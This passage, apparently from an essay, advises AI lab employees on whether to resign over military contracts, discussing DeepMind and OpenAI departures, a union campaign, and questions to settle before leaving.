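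Even so, the example should discourage an ordinary employee. If the head of the lab could not get one enforceable sentence, a research engineer is unlikely to get it by staying. Some DeepMind staff had reached that conclusion earlier. In April 2024, after Google began selling DeepMind's technology to governments through its cloud business, one employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

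A leader can also lose influence while still in the post. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman, and The Decoder, citing Semafor, reports that he had handed over daily operations about a year earlier. If that is right, he had already stepped back when Google negotiated the Pentagon contract. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, which a Google spokesperson disputed. An employee who stays because she trusts a particular leader should check from time to time what that leader still controls.

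### The case for leaving

Some people leave to stop taking part, whether or not their leaving changes anything. Mayrhofer's pacifism is a reason of this kind, so it doesn't depend on evidence about whether resignations work. People who leave in the hope of changing something do need that evidence.

Turner gives both kinds of reason. When Google signed, he found that he could not do any more work. He also argues that staying does damage. If people pledge never to support autonomous weapons and then stay when their company sells unrestricted AI to a military that wants them, the company and its customers learn that they can ignore such pledges without consequence, and they will take the next pledge less seriously. This applies most to leaders who made public promises. A junior engineer who never signed anything has less credibility to lose, but if she threatens to resign and then stays, people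 may not believe her next threat.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, went further on October 8, 2026, in an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He addressed all safety-minded staff, including those who have never worked on a government contract. If most of them followed his advice, the labs would struggle to claim that they were handling safety well, and regulators could recruit unusually well-informed people. But the labs would probably keep building models, with fewer people inside who know how to test them. His advice therefore seems better suited to someone whose findings the company ignores than to someone who can still delay a release.

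A third option, for employees who want to stay without relying on their leaders, is to form a union. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind staff in London began a campaign in May to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI lab. The Pentagon deal prompted the campaign, but the organisers had been angry since Google deleted its weapons ban in February 2025. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides were arguing about which staff the union should cover. A union can continue after any one member resigns, but Google signed the Pentagon deal in a day, and a union may take years to win a say over contracts.

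### What the departures changed

There is little sign that resignations changed any military contract in 2026. Kalinowski left five days after OpenAI announced its new wording on surveillance, so her resignation can't have caused the change. OpenAI did consult staff more widely before it published its national security principles in July. She had asked for roughly that kind of deliberation, but so had many other people, and the company has not linked the consultation to her resignation. Google has announced no change to its terms since Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori resigned.

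The best precedent is still Project Maven. Several employees resigned before Google let the contract expire, as Nolan (2026) recounts, but thousands of their colleagues had also signed a petition. The resignations may have convinced executives that the signers were serious, or the petition alone may have been enough.

Turner's theory is that losing a few irreplaceable people might influence Google where mass resignations would not. In one week in June, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. It has offered some staff large retention and equity bonuses, and Turner says Pichai tried to keep Dean. These events support half of the theory, because they show that Google clearly wants to keep its top researchers. Whether it would change a contract to keep one is unknown, because nobody of that rank has publicly made it a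 condition of staying.

The general exodus also makes a resignation on principle easier to miss. An executive who sees dozens of researchers leave for better pay will tend to assume the next one is leaving for pay too. A researcher who wants the company to know she resigned on principle has to give her reason in writing, and it helps if she hasn't taken a job with a competitor. Turner was unemployed when he published his essay and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

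Departures have had a clearer effect on what outsiders know. Turner's essay revealed that Hassabis had asked for an evaluation of a detailed counterproposal, and that Turner never received that evaluation before Google signed. Shoker could explain from experience how often OpenAI's rules had changed. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's resignation. Legislators and journalists can use such information long after the contract is signed, but it does not help people who might be harmed under the contract in the meantime.

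### Questions to answer before deciding

**What authority do I have?** She should judge this by the past year, not by her job title. She can list the decisions she commented on, the changes that followed, and the times somebody had to answer her in writing. If the list is empty, she should ask for something specific, such as the right to a written reply before the company signs. She would learn more from a refusal than from another year of waiting. She should also find out whether she can turn down a single project. Mayrhofer gave notice in June and stayed until the end of August to hand over his work, but he immediately stopped working on any AI system that the Pentagon agreement might cover. Some managers would let an employee withdraw from such work without resigning.

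It is best to write down early which event would make you leave, because a company's rules can change in small steps, none of which seems worth resigning over. Someone at Google who had chosen "if the company drops its ban on weapons" would have left in February 2025, while someone who had chosen "if it signs a military contract without binding limits" would have left in April 2026, as Turner decided to. Both conditions are reasonable, but they were met 14 months apart, and a person who has chosen neither may still be deciding when the next contract arrives.

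The event also has to be one that she would hear about. "I will leave if our model helps to kill civilians" would be hard to act on, because Dario Amodei could not find out how the military had used Claude around the time of the Minab strike, and an engineer will know less than he does. She is more likely to learn that the company has removed a monitoring tool, overruled a written finding, or refused to tell staff what a contract permits. She could show what she has written to a friend outside the company, who can ask her about it later.

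**What can I say after I leave?** Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after Vox reported it that May. Before giving notice, an employee should have her own lawyer read anything she has signed and any exit terms the company offers. Her duty to keep classified work and trade secrets confidential continues after she leaves.

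Researchers who keep most private conversations confidential may still have plenty to say. Turner avoided the press during his campaign and later left out most private conversations, but he did publish a generic version of his proposal. He had written the original on his holiday time, which probably helped. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, took the opposite approach when he resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his resignation letter that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. The letter drew more than seven million views, but it named no decision that the company could defend or reverse, and Gizmodo concluded that he was deeply concerned about "something".

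Someone close to resigning could first draft her public statement and ask a lawyer what she would have to remove. If the statement still includes a specific clause, date or decision, colleagues and lawmakers will have something to act on. If only general unease remains, she may do more good by staying long enough to get her objection and the company's answer on record.
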